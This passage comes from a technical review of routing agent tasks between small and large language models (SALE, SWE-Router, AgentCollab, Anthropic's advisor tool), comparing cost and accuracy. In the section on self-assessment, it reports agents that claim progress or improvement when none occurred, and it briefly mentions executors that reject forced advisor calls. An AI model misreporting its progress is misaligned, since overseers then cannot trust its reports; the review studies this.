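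Alazraki and colleagues also tested the auction with other small models. With Google's Gemma 3 models, it assigned 80% of the hardest coding tasks to the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. When they added Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B to the Qwen3 agents, the two added models received 28% of all tasks but only 10% of the hardest. These choices look sensible, but the researchers don't report how many tasks the agents solved.

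HST-Bench's one-hour limit is also short by current standards. *BixBench3* (2026) describes another benchmark, SWE-Marathon, whose 20 software projects would take a human expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. A hundred-token plan can cover most of what matters in a ten-minute search, but little of a project whose main difficulties appear only after days of work. SALE also can't replace an agent after choosing it.

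## SWE-Router: deciding after the small model has started

SWE-Router chooses a model later than SALE does. A small model starts work on a software bug, and a trained predictor evaluates its first few steps. Then either the small model finishes the job or a large model starts over.

Suppose the users of two programs each report, in the same words, that exporting a table drops the last row. In the first program, a loop stops one row early, and the fix is a single character. In the second, three modules count rows differently, and all of them have to change. A router that reads only the report has to pick the same model for both bugs. The small model will probably leave the second bug unfixed, and choosing the large one means the user overpays for the first. More training data can't help, because the reports are identical, but an agent could find the difference by opening the export code.

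### How SWE-Router chooses

The procedure that Son and colleagues designed has three stages.

1. The small model works on the bug for a fixed number of steps, K. If it submits a fix before then, the system returns that fix.
2. A predictor reads the report and these steps, and estimates the chance that the small model will eventually fix the bug.
3. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the small model continues to the end. Otherwise the large model starts from the original report.

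The predictor is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with a small classifier added. To train it, Son and colleagues ran each small model on about 1,700 bugs from SWE-smith, a dataset of bugs planted in real projects, and on 400 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. They labelled each run by whether the final fix passed the tests. Training is cheap because it needs no runs of the large model. The SWE-smith training runs cost $70 with GPT-5 mini, while running Gemini 3 Pro on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified cost $391.

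The drawback is that the predictor learns nothing about the large model. The general routing rule compares both models' chances of solving the same task, but SWE-Router treats the large model's chance as a constant. It is therefore as likely to escalate a bug that neither model can fix as one that only the large model can fix.

Son and colleagues have the large model start over, partly to keep the small model's mistakes away from it and partly because learning when to continue would require many expensive runs of the large model from half-finished work. The user pays for the small model's abandoned steps as well as the large model's full run. A complete GPT-5 mini run averages 3 cents and a Gemini run 78 cents, so a few abandoned steps add less than 4%.

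### What the theorem covers

Son and colleagues prove that reading the first steps can't make an optimal choice worse. Let *V*(*Z*) be the expected utility (success minus weighted cost) of picking the best model given information *Z*. If *Q* is the report, and *S* is the report plus the first steps, then

*V*(*S*) ≥ *V*(*Q*)

The intuition is that anyone who has seen the steps can ignore them and choose as before. The published proof looks at the gap in utility between the two models. With only the report, a router knows the average gap over all the bugs that share that report, and bugs that favour the small model cancel out bugs that favour the large one. The first steps separate some of these bugs, so less cancels out. With invented utilities, and typos and rewrites equally common:

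| | Typo | Rewrite | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Large model | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A router that reads only the bug report picks the large model every time and averages 0.6. If the first steps reveal the kind of bug, the router can use the small model for typos and the large one for rewrites, which raises its average to 0.7.

The small model's steps help the router only if they sometimes change its choice of model. Son and colleagues go too far when they add that the gain is strictly positive whenever the steps carry any information about the gap. If the large model's utility on typos were 0.95, the steps would still indicate how far ahead it was, but the router would pick the large model for both kinds of bug and gain nothing.

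The theorem also leaves out the cost of gathering the information. In the example, half the tasks escalate, which wastes the steps the small model has already taken. Looking first is therefore worthwhile only if those wasted steps cost less than 0.2 in the same units. They also make the user wait longer.

Another assumption is that the router uses the true probabilities given its input. A trained predictor only estimates them, and a longer input gives it more chances to learn patterns that don't hold elsewhere.

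### Results on 100 bugs

Son and colleagues paired GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek V3.2 with a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek solved 62.4% of SWE-bench Verified at 4.5 cents a task, compared with 55.6% for GPT-5 mini and 70.4% for Gemini. They used 400 of the benchmark's bugs for training and the other 100 for testing.

Their main measure is Route-AUC. Raising the threshold sends more bugs to the large model, which traces a curve of bugs fixed against cost. Both axes are rescaled so that the small model alone sits at (0, 0) and the large model alone at (1, 1), and Route-AUC is the area under the curve. Mixing the models at random gives a straight line and an area of 0.5, while matching the large model's success at the small model's cost would give 1. (Son and colleagues write that random mixing scores 0, but this contradicts their definition and their results, in which routers that barely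 beat guessing score about 0.5.)

The table also gives AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a bug the small model fixed above one it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Steps read (K) | GPT-5 mini: AUROC | GPT-5 mini: Route-AUC | DeepSeek: AUROC | DeepSeek: Route-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (report only) | 0.613 | 0.549 | 0.620 | 0.627 |
| 1 | 0.597 | 0.702 | 0.597 | 0.768 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.703 | 0.605 | 0.780 |
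| 3 | 0.586 | 0.694 | 0.603 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.617 | 0.709 | 0.596 | 0.718 |

The best score, 0.780 for the DeepSeek pair, came from K = 2 and is 15.3 points above the version that reads only the report. Son and colleagues plot their curves for K = 3, which scored 0.750. With GPT-5 mini, every version that read at least one step beat the strongest baseline, a logistic regression on the report's text, by more than 12 points.

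The predictor's AUROC stayed about the same or fell slightly when it read the steps, yet Route-AUC rose sharply after a single step. One possible reason is that routing also depends on whether the large model fixes the bugs it receives, which AUROC doesn't measure.

Chance may also explain the gains. If the 100 test bugs resemble the full benchmark, Gemini fixes only about eight more of them than DeepSeek does. A gain of 15.3 points in Route-AUC is then about 1.2 extra bugs fixed, averaged along the curve. For the GPT-5 mini pair, the gain at K = 3 is about two bugs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran the same agents ten times on all 500 bugs and found that an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs. Scores vary more on 100 bugs. Both pairs showed gains, but the two tests used the same bugs and the same large model.

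Reading the small model's first steps also didn't improve SWE-Router's predictions on SWE-smith bugs from projects it hadn't trained on. With GPT-5 mini, the version that read only the bug report scored 0.626, while the versions that read one to four steps scored between 0.482 and 0.547. With DeepSeek, the steps barely changed the score. Son and colleagues attribute this to differences between the projects. A company would face the same kind of difference with its own codebase, so it should test the predictor there before relying on it.

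### How a mix can beat the large model

At some thresholds, SWE-Router fixed more bugs than Gemini alone. Like SALE, it can beat its largest model because the models fail on different tasks. Suppose that out of 100 bugs, Gemini fixes 70, DeepSeek fixes 62, and 55 of these are the same. DeepSeek fixes seven that Gemini misses, so a perfect router would fix 77. A router that fixes five of those seven but misses three that only Gemini can fix would fix 72.

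Some of these differences are due to chance, though, which no router can predict. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, Devstral 2 fixed 63.5% of bugs in an average attempt but 76.2% at least once in five attempts, so separate runs of the same model also fix different bugs.

### What the first steps reveal

Much larger studies also find that an agent's early steps are weak evidence of whether it will succeed. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded coding runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same bug. By 20,000 tokens, the agent had tested code in 88% of the runs in their main dataset but had edited code in only 33%. Reading the run up to that point modestly improved predictions of which bugs the agent would fix, but gave almost no indication of which of two attempts at the same bug would succeed (AUROC of about 0.50, where 0.50 is chance).

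The first steps therefore provide some information about the bug but very little about whether this attempt is going well. That can be enough for SWE-Router, which only needs to find bugs that are too hard for the small model, but it isn't enough to justify restarting with the same model. When Srinivasan and colleagues replayed the runs under a fixed token limit, in 216 of 224 settings letting the agent continue gave a higher success rate at lower cost than restarting it.

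The agent's own uncertainty doesn't help much either. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), none of five uncertainty measures averaged an AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run. Using a separate language model as a judge may work better. In *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), such a judge compared unfinished attempts at the same bug, using criteria written for that bug. Reading 20 steps at a time, it picked attempts that succeeded 64.8% of the time, compared with 58.6% for a random pick. But SWE-Router reads only one to four steps, and running a judge costs extra.

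### Restart or continue

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the decision to restart. On SWE-bench Verified, it switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7, and from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-5.6 Sol, at seven points. These ranged from the step by which 5% of the small model's own runs on bugs of similar difficulty had ended to the step by which half had. The table averages over these points and includes only bugs where a switch occurred. Costs are per task and include the small model's work.

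| | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 60.7% | $0.40 | 58.7% | $0.06 |
| Large model alone | 79.2% | $0.72 | 83.7% | $0.47 |
| Restart with the large model | 79.2% | $0.90 | 83.7% | $0.51 |
| Continue with the full history | 69.2% | $1.61 | 67.5% | $0.36 |
| Continue with the small model's summary | 71.8% | $0.75 | 68.8% | $0.27 |
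| Continue with the edited files only | 72.4% | $0.81 | 79.7% | $0.50 |

Ganz and colleagues calculated the restart row by reusing the large model's results and adding the cost of the abandoned steps, so its success rate matches the large model's. For the Claude pair, restarting was cheaper and more successful than continuing with the full history. Continuing required Opus to process all of Haiku's many steps, which made each Opus step 2.2 times as expensive as when it received Haiku's summary. For the GPT pair, restarting raised the success rate by 16 percentage points but cost 15 cents more per task, or about 93 cents per extra bug fixed.

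In both pairs, the large model did better when it kept the small model's edits but not its history, which supports Son and colleagues' worry about inherited reasoning. The edits can also do harm, since the large model solved even more bugs when it restarted from clean files. In *SWE-Residual* (2026), three agents that started from earlier work failed between 62% and 81% of the tasks they had completed from a clean start. Some of these failures are due to chance, because an agent would also fail some of those tasks on a second clean attempt.

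The small model's abandoned steps also added more to the cost here than in SWE-Router. For the Claude pair, they added 18 cents, a quarter of the price of an Opus run, because the switches came later and Haiku costs more than half as much per task as Opus.

Continuing from the small model's state can still be better than restarting when the small model has made progress that is easy to keep. Lei and Huang rebuilt SWE-Router for ALFWorld, the simulated household, with Qwen3.5-9B as the small model and Qwen3.6-27B as the large one. Restarting solved 115 of 274 tasks. Continuing solved 106 with the same threshold. With a new threshold chosen for continuing, it solved 147, at 3% higher cost. In ALFWorld, an object that the small model has picked up stays picked up. The large model also received only a short record of actions and results, without the small model's reasoning.

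Web research falls in between. On BrowseComp questions, Ganz and colleagues found that continuing with the full history recovered 96% of GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage over Luna. But the inherited searches saved Sol only three of its 33 calls, and restarting was cheaper.

### Stopping partway through an answer

A system can also escalate before the small model has finished even one answer. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, updates an estimate of the small model's chance of success after every token and stops it when the estimate falls too low. This approach puts a price on the waiting that Son and colleagues' theorem treats as free. If the only alternative to escalating now were to let the small model finish, the system should escalate when the estimate falls below

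*q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*

Here *q* is the large model's chance of success, *γ* the cost of escalating, *L* the penalty for a wrong answer, *κ* the cost of a token and *T* − *t* the number of tokens left.

This rule escalates too early because it ignores what the next few tokens might reveal. In a simulation where the small model was right 60% of the time, the threshold started at 83%, so the rule escalated 62% of questions at the first token. A rule that accounted for the value of waiting escalated 40% of questions in total instead of 68%, and got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, at lower cost.

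Shaikh's test on real models used a simpler version with a constant threshold. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B attempted 257 short Python problems from MBPP, and a logistic regression estimated the model's chance of success from running averages of three measures of its token-level confidence. With a threshold of 0.5, the system escalated 37% of the problems to the 7B version, on average 29% of the way through the answer. The system solved 74.7% of the problems, compared with 62.3% for the small model alone and 80.9% for the large one. No escalation policy could have exceeded 83.3%, because both models failed the remaining problems.

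By stopping early, the system generated 14,841 tokens, 30% fewer than the 21,273 generated by escalating after a full answer, at about the same accuracy. This count weights tokens from the 7B and 1.5B models equally, although a 7B token takes nearly five times as much computation. If both methods used the large model equally and tokens were weighted by model size, the saving would be about 15%.

Stopping early also means deciding on weaker evidence. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. The method also needs the probability of each token while the model is writing, which many hosted models don't provide.

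Each problem in the test needed one short function, not the multiple steps of an agent task. The answers averaged about 60 tokens, and the models used no tools. The large model had solved its problems from scratch, so the test didn't measure the effect of handing over a partial answer. In a long bug fix, low confidence while writing one command might mean that the small model needs help with that step rather than a restart of the whole task.

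## AgentCollab: handing over when the small model reports no progress

SWE-Router hands the whole task to the large model, but an agent that is stuck on one part of a task may need help only with that part. In AgentCollab, the small model evaluates its own progress after every step. If it reports none, the large model takes control for a few steps and then gives it back. *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this mainly on web research. *Towards Efficient Agents* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2025), from Huawei, includes an earlier version as one of four methods for speeding up agents.

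### The loop

The large model takes the first few steps. It works out what the user wants, splits the problem into intermediate goals and plans the searches. Then the small model takes over.

After each step, the model in control summarises what has changed since the previous step. It then writes a sentence or two on whether this is significant progress towards the goal, ending with TRUE or FALSE. If the small model writes TRUE, it continues. If it writes FALSE, the large model takes the next step with the full history and judges its own progress in the same way. Control returns to the small model when the large model reports progress or reaches its step limit. The judgement takes 10 to 20 words and reuses the prompt cache, so it adds little time.

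In one example, the agent had to find a historic document signed by several nations, with an English copy in a Chinese museum. When the large model planned only the opening and the small model did the rest, the small model kept returning to the Cairo Declaration and never found the right document. In AgentCollab, the small model reported that it was stuck. The large model then found the answer, a United Nations conference album in the Museum of Overseas Chinese History, and the small model finished the task. However, the small model's plan for its next search already named the album when it reported that it was stuck, so it might have found the answer anyway.

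### How long the large model keeps control

The large model can take at most *B* steps before control returns, where

*B* = min(*B*<sub>max</sub>, *B*<sub>0</sub> + *kl*)

Here *l* is the number of consecutive negative judgements, *B*<sub>0</sub> is the starting limit, *k* sets how fast the limit grows and *B*<sub>max</sub> is a ceiling. Gao and colleagues use *B*<sub>0</sub> = 2 and *k* = 2, so the limit is 4 steps after one negative judgement, 6 after two in a row and 8 after three, unless the ceiling is lower. With *k* = 0, the limit is always 2.

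The limit matters only when the large model is stuck too, because otherwise the small model takes over again as soon as the large one reports progress. If neither model can make progress and the limit is fixed at 2, the small model takes one step and the large model two, over and over, so the model changes at two of every three steps. With a limit of 8, it changes at only two of every nine, which makes better use of the prompt cache.

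The growing limit reduced the share of steps at which the system switched models from 49.6% to 45.1%. With about 20 steps per task, that is still roughly four escalations per task. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 33.9% on BrowseComp_zh, a set of 289 Chinese questions that require long web searches. That difference of four questions could easily be due to chance, and Lin and colleagues had earlier reported 33.8% for the fixed limit with models of the same sizes.

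The published procedure has no rule for giving up on a task. Failed tasks generally took more steps than successful ones and relied more on the large model, so AgentCollab spends much of its large-model time on tasks it fails.

### Results on web research

The main tests used DeepDiver V2, Huawei's research agent, with openPangu models of 7 and 38 billion parameters. On BrowseComp_zh, the small model alone answered 18.3% of the questions correctly, the large model alone 34.6%, and AgentCollab 33.9%. AgentCollab ran 1.36 times as fast as the large model alone, while the small model alone ran 1.54 times as fast. AgentCollab therefore kept 96% of the large model's accuracy advantage over the small one and saved three-quarters as much time as the small model did.

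The results were weaker with WebSailor, a research agent built on older Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The small model alone scored 14.2% and the large model 25.5%. AgentCollab scored 22.5% and ran 1.50 times as fast as the large model. It averaged 8.5 steps, compared with 10.4 for the small model and 7.8 for the large one.

Gao and colleagues also adapted RouteLLM and FrugalGPT to choose a model at every step. The table shows results on GAIA, a benchmark of research and tool-use tasks for general assistants. Speeds are relative to the large model.

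| Method | DeepDiver: solved | Steps | Speed | WebSailor: solved | Steps | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 35.9% | 24.2 | 1.68× | 37.9% | 12.0 | 2.16× |
| Large model alone | 54.2% | 18.5 | 1.00× | 53.2% | 8.3 | 1.00× |
| Random switching | 38.6% | 23.0 | 1.19× | 40.7% | 12.3 | 1.22× |
| RouteLLM, adapted | 45.1% | 24.6 | 1.16× | 45.6% | 10.8 | 1.34× |
| FrugalGPT, adapted | 44.3% | 22.4 | 1.33× | 44.9% | 11.3 | 1.29× |
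| AgentCollab | 52.3% | 21.0 | 1.45× | 51.0% | 9.4 | 1.57× |

AgentCollab was faster and more accurate than either adapted router, though neither router was designed for this use. It also outscored Miroflow, the most accurate rival system, which solved 49.6% with DeepDiver and 48.7% with WebSailor. On xbench-DeepSearch, another web-research benchmark, AgentCollab came within 1.3 points of the large model with DeepDiver and 2.7 points with WebSailor.

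Gao and colleagues measured these savings in time on their own hardware and left the cost in money to future work. They also ran AgentCollab with commercial models on BrowseComp_zh, where GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 scored 32.8% and Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.6%. Without scores for each of those models alone, these results don't show whether switching helped.

### Why a faster model can finish later

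The time an agent needs is the number of steps multiplied by the time per step. On GAIA, DeepDiver's small model took each step about 2.2 times as fast as the large one but needed 1.3 times as many steps, so on average it finished much sooner. On a task where it got stuck repeating itself and needed three times as many steps, it would finish later. Gao and colleagues show a case in which the small model followed an unproductive line of reasoning for so long that it took more time than the large model.

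Lin and colleagues give a similar example with a single model, which they compressed by storing its parameters less precisely. The compressed model generated 45% more tokens per second, and the time spent on ordinary work fell from 45 to 30 seconds per task. But it made more mistakes in calculations and tool calls, so the time spent recovering from them rose from 5 to 55 seconds. In total, a task took 85 seconds instead of 50. These figures are better as an illustration than as a measurement, because they report that the uncompressed model had a success rate of 88.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, far above any model's score at the time.

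### How good the small model has to be

Gao and colleagues conclude that switching helps more when the gap between the two models is larger, but their results with WebSailor on BrowseComp_zh don't fully support this.

| Models | Correct | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3B alone | 9.7% | 9.4 |
| 7B alone | 14.2% | 10.4 |
| 32B alone | 25.5% | 7.8 |
| 3B with 7B | 12.5% | 11.4 |
| 3B with 32B | 12.8% | 9.1 |
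| 7B with 32B | 22.5% | 8.5 |

The 3B and 32B models differ most in size, and together they scored lower than the 7B model alone. They closed only a fifth of the gap between their individual scores, whereas the 7B and 32B pair closed almost three-quarters of theirs. They were also slower, running at 1.40 times the 32B model's speed compared with 1.50 for the 7B and 32B pair. A likely explanation is that the 3B model often failed to notice that it was stuck, so the 32B model took over too late or not at all. If so, the small model has to be good enough to judge its own work.

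The small and large models don't have to come from the same developer. Within DeepDiver, a 7B Qwen model scored 32.6% when paired with the 38B Pangu model and 32.4% when paired with a 32B Qwen model.

Giving each model a fixed role worked less well than switching. DeepDiver has a planner, which divides up the question, and an information seeker, which searches and reads. The agent scored 24.6% with the large model only as planner and 27.3% with it only as information seeker. A good plan doesn't help much if the model carrying it out misses the evidence, which is a problem for designs that rely on a large model's plan to make the remaining work easy.

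Checking progress less often saved little time and lowered accuracy. With a check every five steps instead of every step, DeepDiver's speed rose from 1.36 to 1.43 times the large model's, but its accuracy fell from 33.9% to 31.8%. WebSailor's accuracy fell from 22.5% to 19.4%. Most of the loss came from longer tasks, where a small model that has gone wrong can waste more steps before the next check.

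### Handing over in both directions

AgentCollab passes the full history every time control changes. Ganz and colleagues tested a single handover with the full history. It recovered 96% of the large model's advantage on web research, the same share that AgentCollab recovered with DeepDiver, but less than half on software bugs. AgentCollab's results are therefore weak evidence that the same loop would work for coding.

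Returning to the small model looks safer. Ganz and colleagues also tested a single switch from the large model to the small one on software bugs. The table includes only bugs that the large model was still working on at the switch.

| | Claude: solved | Claude: cost | GPT: solved | GPT: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 54.6% | $0.41 | 63.6% | $0.05 |
| Large model alone | 75.8% | $0.85 | 85.8% | $0.47 |
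| Large, then small with the full history | 65.6% | $0.51 | 81.0% | $0.41 |
| Large, then small with the edited files only | 60.9% | $0.59 | 75.4% | $0.43 |

The small model did better when it could read the large model's work, but the large model did better when it couldn't read the small model's work. A version of AgentCollab for coding might therefore give the large model only the edited files or a summary, and give the small model everything. Nobody has tested this with repeated switches. Anthropic's advisor tool avoids the problem because the large model gives advice without taking control.

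### Can a model tell that it is stuck?

AgentCollab depends on the small model's assessment of its own progress. About 3% of progress checks wrongly reported progress in DeepDiver, compared with 7% in WebSailor. Gao and colleagues give this difference as one reason for WebSailor's weaker results. They inspected these errors manually and found that over 95% were corrected at the next step and nearly all within two steps.

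Agents' self-assessments were much less reliable in other experiments. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly revise a piece of work, while simulated users it couldn't see determined whether each change helped. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought no measured gain. A separate judge that could read all the work did little better, and 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse. When the work itself contained the evidence of success, the judge's false approvals disappeared.

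Web research lies between these two cases. The agent can check whether a search has turned up anything new, which may be why its progress reports were fairly reliable, but it can't check whether a new lead will end in the right answer. Park and Choi's pilot used one agent and few tasks, but it suggests using an outside check, such as a test that now passes, wherever one exists.

Agents can also misjudge their progress. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had customer-service agents end each message with a tag for the stage of the task, and compared the tags with the actual state of the customer's account or device. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 87% of the time before they had changed anything and after they had finished, but at most 11.5% of the time in between. Most wrong tags named a stage that the agent had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was always right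 in the middle of a task but recognised only 48% of finished tasks as finished. If models in AgentCollab underrate their progress in the same way, the agent would escalate unnecessarily, which would take extra time but not leave it stuck. The comparison is loose, though, because a stage tag doesn't measure whether an agent is stuck.

A small model's judgement of difficulty can be even less useful before it starts. In RSI-Router's experiments, such judgements did no better than random choice. After a step, the model at least has a result to judge.

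A system can also check for trouble without asking the small model. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal activations with those recorded during its past successes and failures. If they look too much like the failures, Claude Opus 5 takes over for the rest of the task. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B alone solved 37.4%. With escalation, and with Opus also planning the subtasks, the system solved 67.9% and cost 20% less than Opus alone, which solved 72.9%. The small model can't mislead this check by wrongly reporting progress, but the check needs access to the model's internals, which most commercial models don't provide.

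### How sure a model wants to be

A model can correctly estimate its chances of being right and still escalate too often or too rarely, depending on its confidence threshold for acting alone. In April 2026, researchers measured this threshold in eight models by having them predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan or which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case to a person. Some prompts stated how accurate such predictions usually were, so the researchers could find the accuracy at which each model switched from escalating to acting.

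If a mistake costs four times as much as a human review, the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. At 60%, acting has an expected cost of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 reviews, so asking a person is cheaper. The models' actual thresholds ranged from 53% to over 100%, so some escalated even when they should have been certain. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold. The thresholds of Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-397B were 25 percentage points apart, and those of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini were 38 points apart. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, and within the same family some overestimated it while others underestimated it.

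Telling the models what mistakes and reviews cost helped mainly when they could also reason at length before choosing. With both, their choices were close to optimal. A model fine-tuned on worked examples of the cost calculation did better still, making the optimal choice at least 98% of the time, including on film preferences, which it hadn't trained on.

But the model had learned to do the calculation without learning to estimate its own accuracy. When the prompt left out the accuracy figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then calculated correctly with it. On hotel bookings and loans, the share of optimal choices fell to about 84%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the made-up figure was close to the threshold, the share fell to between 48% and 68%.

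An agent choosing whether to call a larger model rarely has such a figure, so it faces the harder version of the problem. Shaikh proves that the size of the error in an estimate limits the extra cost it causes, and argues that improving the estimates helps more than improving the switching rule.

The calculation also changes when the helper is another model. The experiments treated a human review as always correct, but a large model can be wrong. If it is right 80% of the time and calling it costs a quarter as much as a mistake, the small model should escalate only when its own chance of being right is below 80% − 25% = 55%. This calculation assumes, as SWE-Router does, that the large model is equally reliable on every task.

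AgentCollab's prompt has each model judge only whether progress was "significant" and leaves the meaning of that word to the model. It doesn't mention costs or the larger model. If small models differ on what counts as significant as much as they do on when to ask a person, replacing one with a newer version could sharply change how often the large model runs, even with the same prompt. A developer can check for this by running both versions on the same past tasks and comparing how often each reports no progress.

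## Anthropic's advisor tool: asking a large model for advice

In April 2026, Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* announced a tool that lets a large model help with hard decisions without taking control of the task. A cheaper model, called the executor, runs the whole task and can call a stronger model, the advisor. The advisor reads everything so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. It never uses tools or writes to the user. This form of escalation is demanding for the small model, which has to notice that it needs help and then act on the advice.

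### One consultation, step by step

*Advisor tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, includes an example in which a user requests a program that runs several jobs at once and shuts down without losing unfinished ones. Sonnet 5 is the executor and Opus 5.5 is the advisor.

1. Sonnet calls the advisor as it would call a search tool. The call is always empty, so Sonnet chooses only the moment. It can't phrase a question or select what the advisor sees.
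2. Anthropic's server sends Opus the full transcript, which includes the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, all earlier messages and results, and whatever Sonnet has written so far in this turn.
3. Opus reasons about the task and writes its advice. In a sample reply, the advice is to stop accepting new jobs first and then wait for the running ones to finish. The server discards the reasoning and passes on only the advice.
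4. Sonnet continues with the advice in its history and writes the program.

All of this normally happens inside one request to Anthropic's servers. If the advisor is overloaded or times out, Sonnet receives an error and continues without advice. The developer receives the advice as readable text when Opus 4.8 is the advisor, but only in encrypted form when Opus 5.5 is.

Anthropic bills each model's tokens at that model's rate. The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens, or 1,400 to 1,800 with the reasoning. In the documentation's sample bill, the advisor reads 823 tokens and writes 1,612, while the executor writes 531. At the August 2026 prices of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, that request would cost 5.3 cents, including 4.4 cents for the advice.

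Output is the largest part of an advisor's cost only when the transcript is short, although Anthropic describes it as the largest part without that condition. Opus 5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so writing 1,600 tokens of advice cost as much as reading an 8,000-token transcript. If the transcript was longer, reading it cost more than writing the advice.

### Consultation, handover and delegation

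After a handover, the user pays the large model's rates for every step it takes. In a consultation, the large model writes one short text and the small model does the rest. The small model also keeps its prompt cache, because the advice only adds text to the end of its history.

The advisor still reads the small model's reasoning, which could mislead it just as that reasoning can mislead a model that takes over. However, the server gives the advisor separate instructions and presents the transcript as quoted material. This may make it easier for the advisor to reject the small model's mistakes, but Anthropic has not published a test of this.

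The main objection is the cost of having the large model read so much context. According to ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation*, Cognition, which develops the coding agent Devin, tried a similar tool called Smart Friend and disliked its cache misses. eesel AI's *Devin Fusion* explains that each consultation sends the whole context again at full price.

Cognition's newer system, Devin Fusion, works the other way round. A large model plans and makes the difficult decisions, then delegates the implementation to a cheaper model. Cognition reports that this cuts the cost of work at the level of Claude Fable by 40%, according to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer. The system doesn't rely on the small model to recognise hard decisions, but it needs the large model for every task.

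### The launch results

Anthropic advertised "near Opus-level intelligence" at close to Sonnet's cost. Its best-known result is for Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as the advisor on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages. The pair scored 2.7 percentage points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. BestHub's *How Anthropic’s Advisor Strategy Boosts Sonnet Scores by 2.7%* gives the figures as 72.1% at $1.09 for Sonnet alone and 74.8% at $0.96 for the pair.

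Adding an expensive model can lower the total cost if a good plan saves the small model enough steps. But the two runs also differed in other ways. Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, in which the model chooses how long to reason before it answers. With the advisor, Sonnet had thinking turned off and a system prompt that Anthropic had written for coding with an advisor. Turning off thinking saves tokens by itself, so the 13-cent saving can't be credited to the advice. The gain of 2.7 points is about eight problems in 300, averaged over five runs.

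The comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is fairer because thinking was off in every run and none of the advised runs used the special prompt. With the advisor, Sonnet again scored higher and cost less per task.

Haiku 4.5 gained much more from Opus 4.6's advice. Its score on BrowseComp rose from 19.7% to 41.2%, again with thinking off. The pair cost 85% less per task than Sonnet alone, though more than Haiku alone. Its score was 29% lower than Sonnet's, which would put Sonnet at about 58%.

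These results compare each pair with Haiku or Sonnet alone, so they don't show how close advice brings either model to Opus. For coding, the documentation makes the more modest claim that Sonnet at medium effort with an Opus advisor roughly matches Sonnet at its default effort and costs less.

### Ten insurance claims

A later test by an Anthropic employee was less favourable. In *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, Lehrburger (2026) built an agent that approves car insurance claims, denies them, sends them to a supervisor or refers them to a fraud unit. The advisor was Opus 5, and each setup processed the same ten claims twice.

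| Setup | Correct out of 20 | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 1.9 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 with advisor | 16 | 11.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 17 | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with advisor | 16 | 6.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 20 | 5.0 cents |
| Opus 5, low effort | 20 | 12.1 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 gathers facts, Sonnet 5 decides | 18 | 1.9 cents |

Haiku with an advisor cost almost as much as Opus alone and got four more claims wrong. Raising Sonnet's effort from low to medium fixed all its mistakes at no extra cost, so neither advised setup was worth using here.

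The agent's instructions include an insurance manual, so its history starts at 13,000 tokens. Having Opus read that once costs 6.5 cents, and a typical reply adds about 4 cents. Judging by the extra cost, Haiku consulted Opus on most of the claims and Sonnet on roughly one in ten. Lehrburger found that the models got the claims right when they consulted Opus. The mistakes were on borderline cases that the small model decided alone, because recognising a hard case takes the same judgement as deciding it.

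Lehrburger therefore recommends triggering a consultation with an outside signal that is easy to check, such as a payout above some amount or a fraud score within a certain range. Some newer executors, including Sonnet 5.5, reject forced calls to the advisor, so developers have to prompt them to consult it instead.

In the last row's setup, a larger model delegates to a smaller one. This setup was the cheapest and missed only one claim, the same one in both runs. The model that decided the claims worked from a condensed list of rules that left out an exception for a policyholder's son who lived at home.

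Ten short claims are weak evidence about long tasks, which are what Anthropic designed the tool for. But Haiku gained five correct answers and Sonnet gained none, which fits the documentation's statement that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. Vincent Schmalbach, a software developer, saw something similar in a single test in Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6 alone had already explained the code correctly for 44 cents, so advice from Opus 4.6 could only refine the answer.

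### When to ask

For coding, Anthropic recommends that the agent consult the advisor after reading a few files but before committing to an approach. On hard tasks, it recommends consulting again after the edits and tests, when the advisor can see the results. In its suggested prompt, Anthropic tells the agent to save its work before that last call, in case the session ends while the agent waits.

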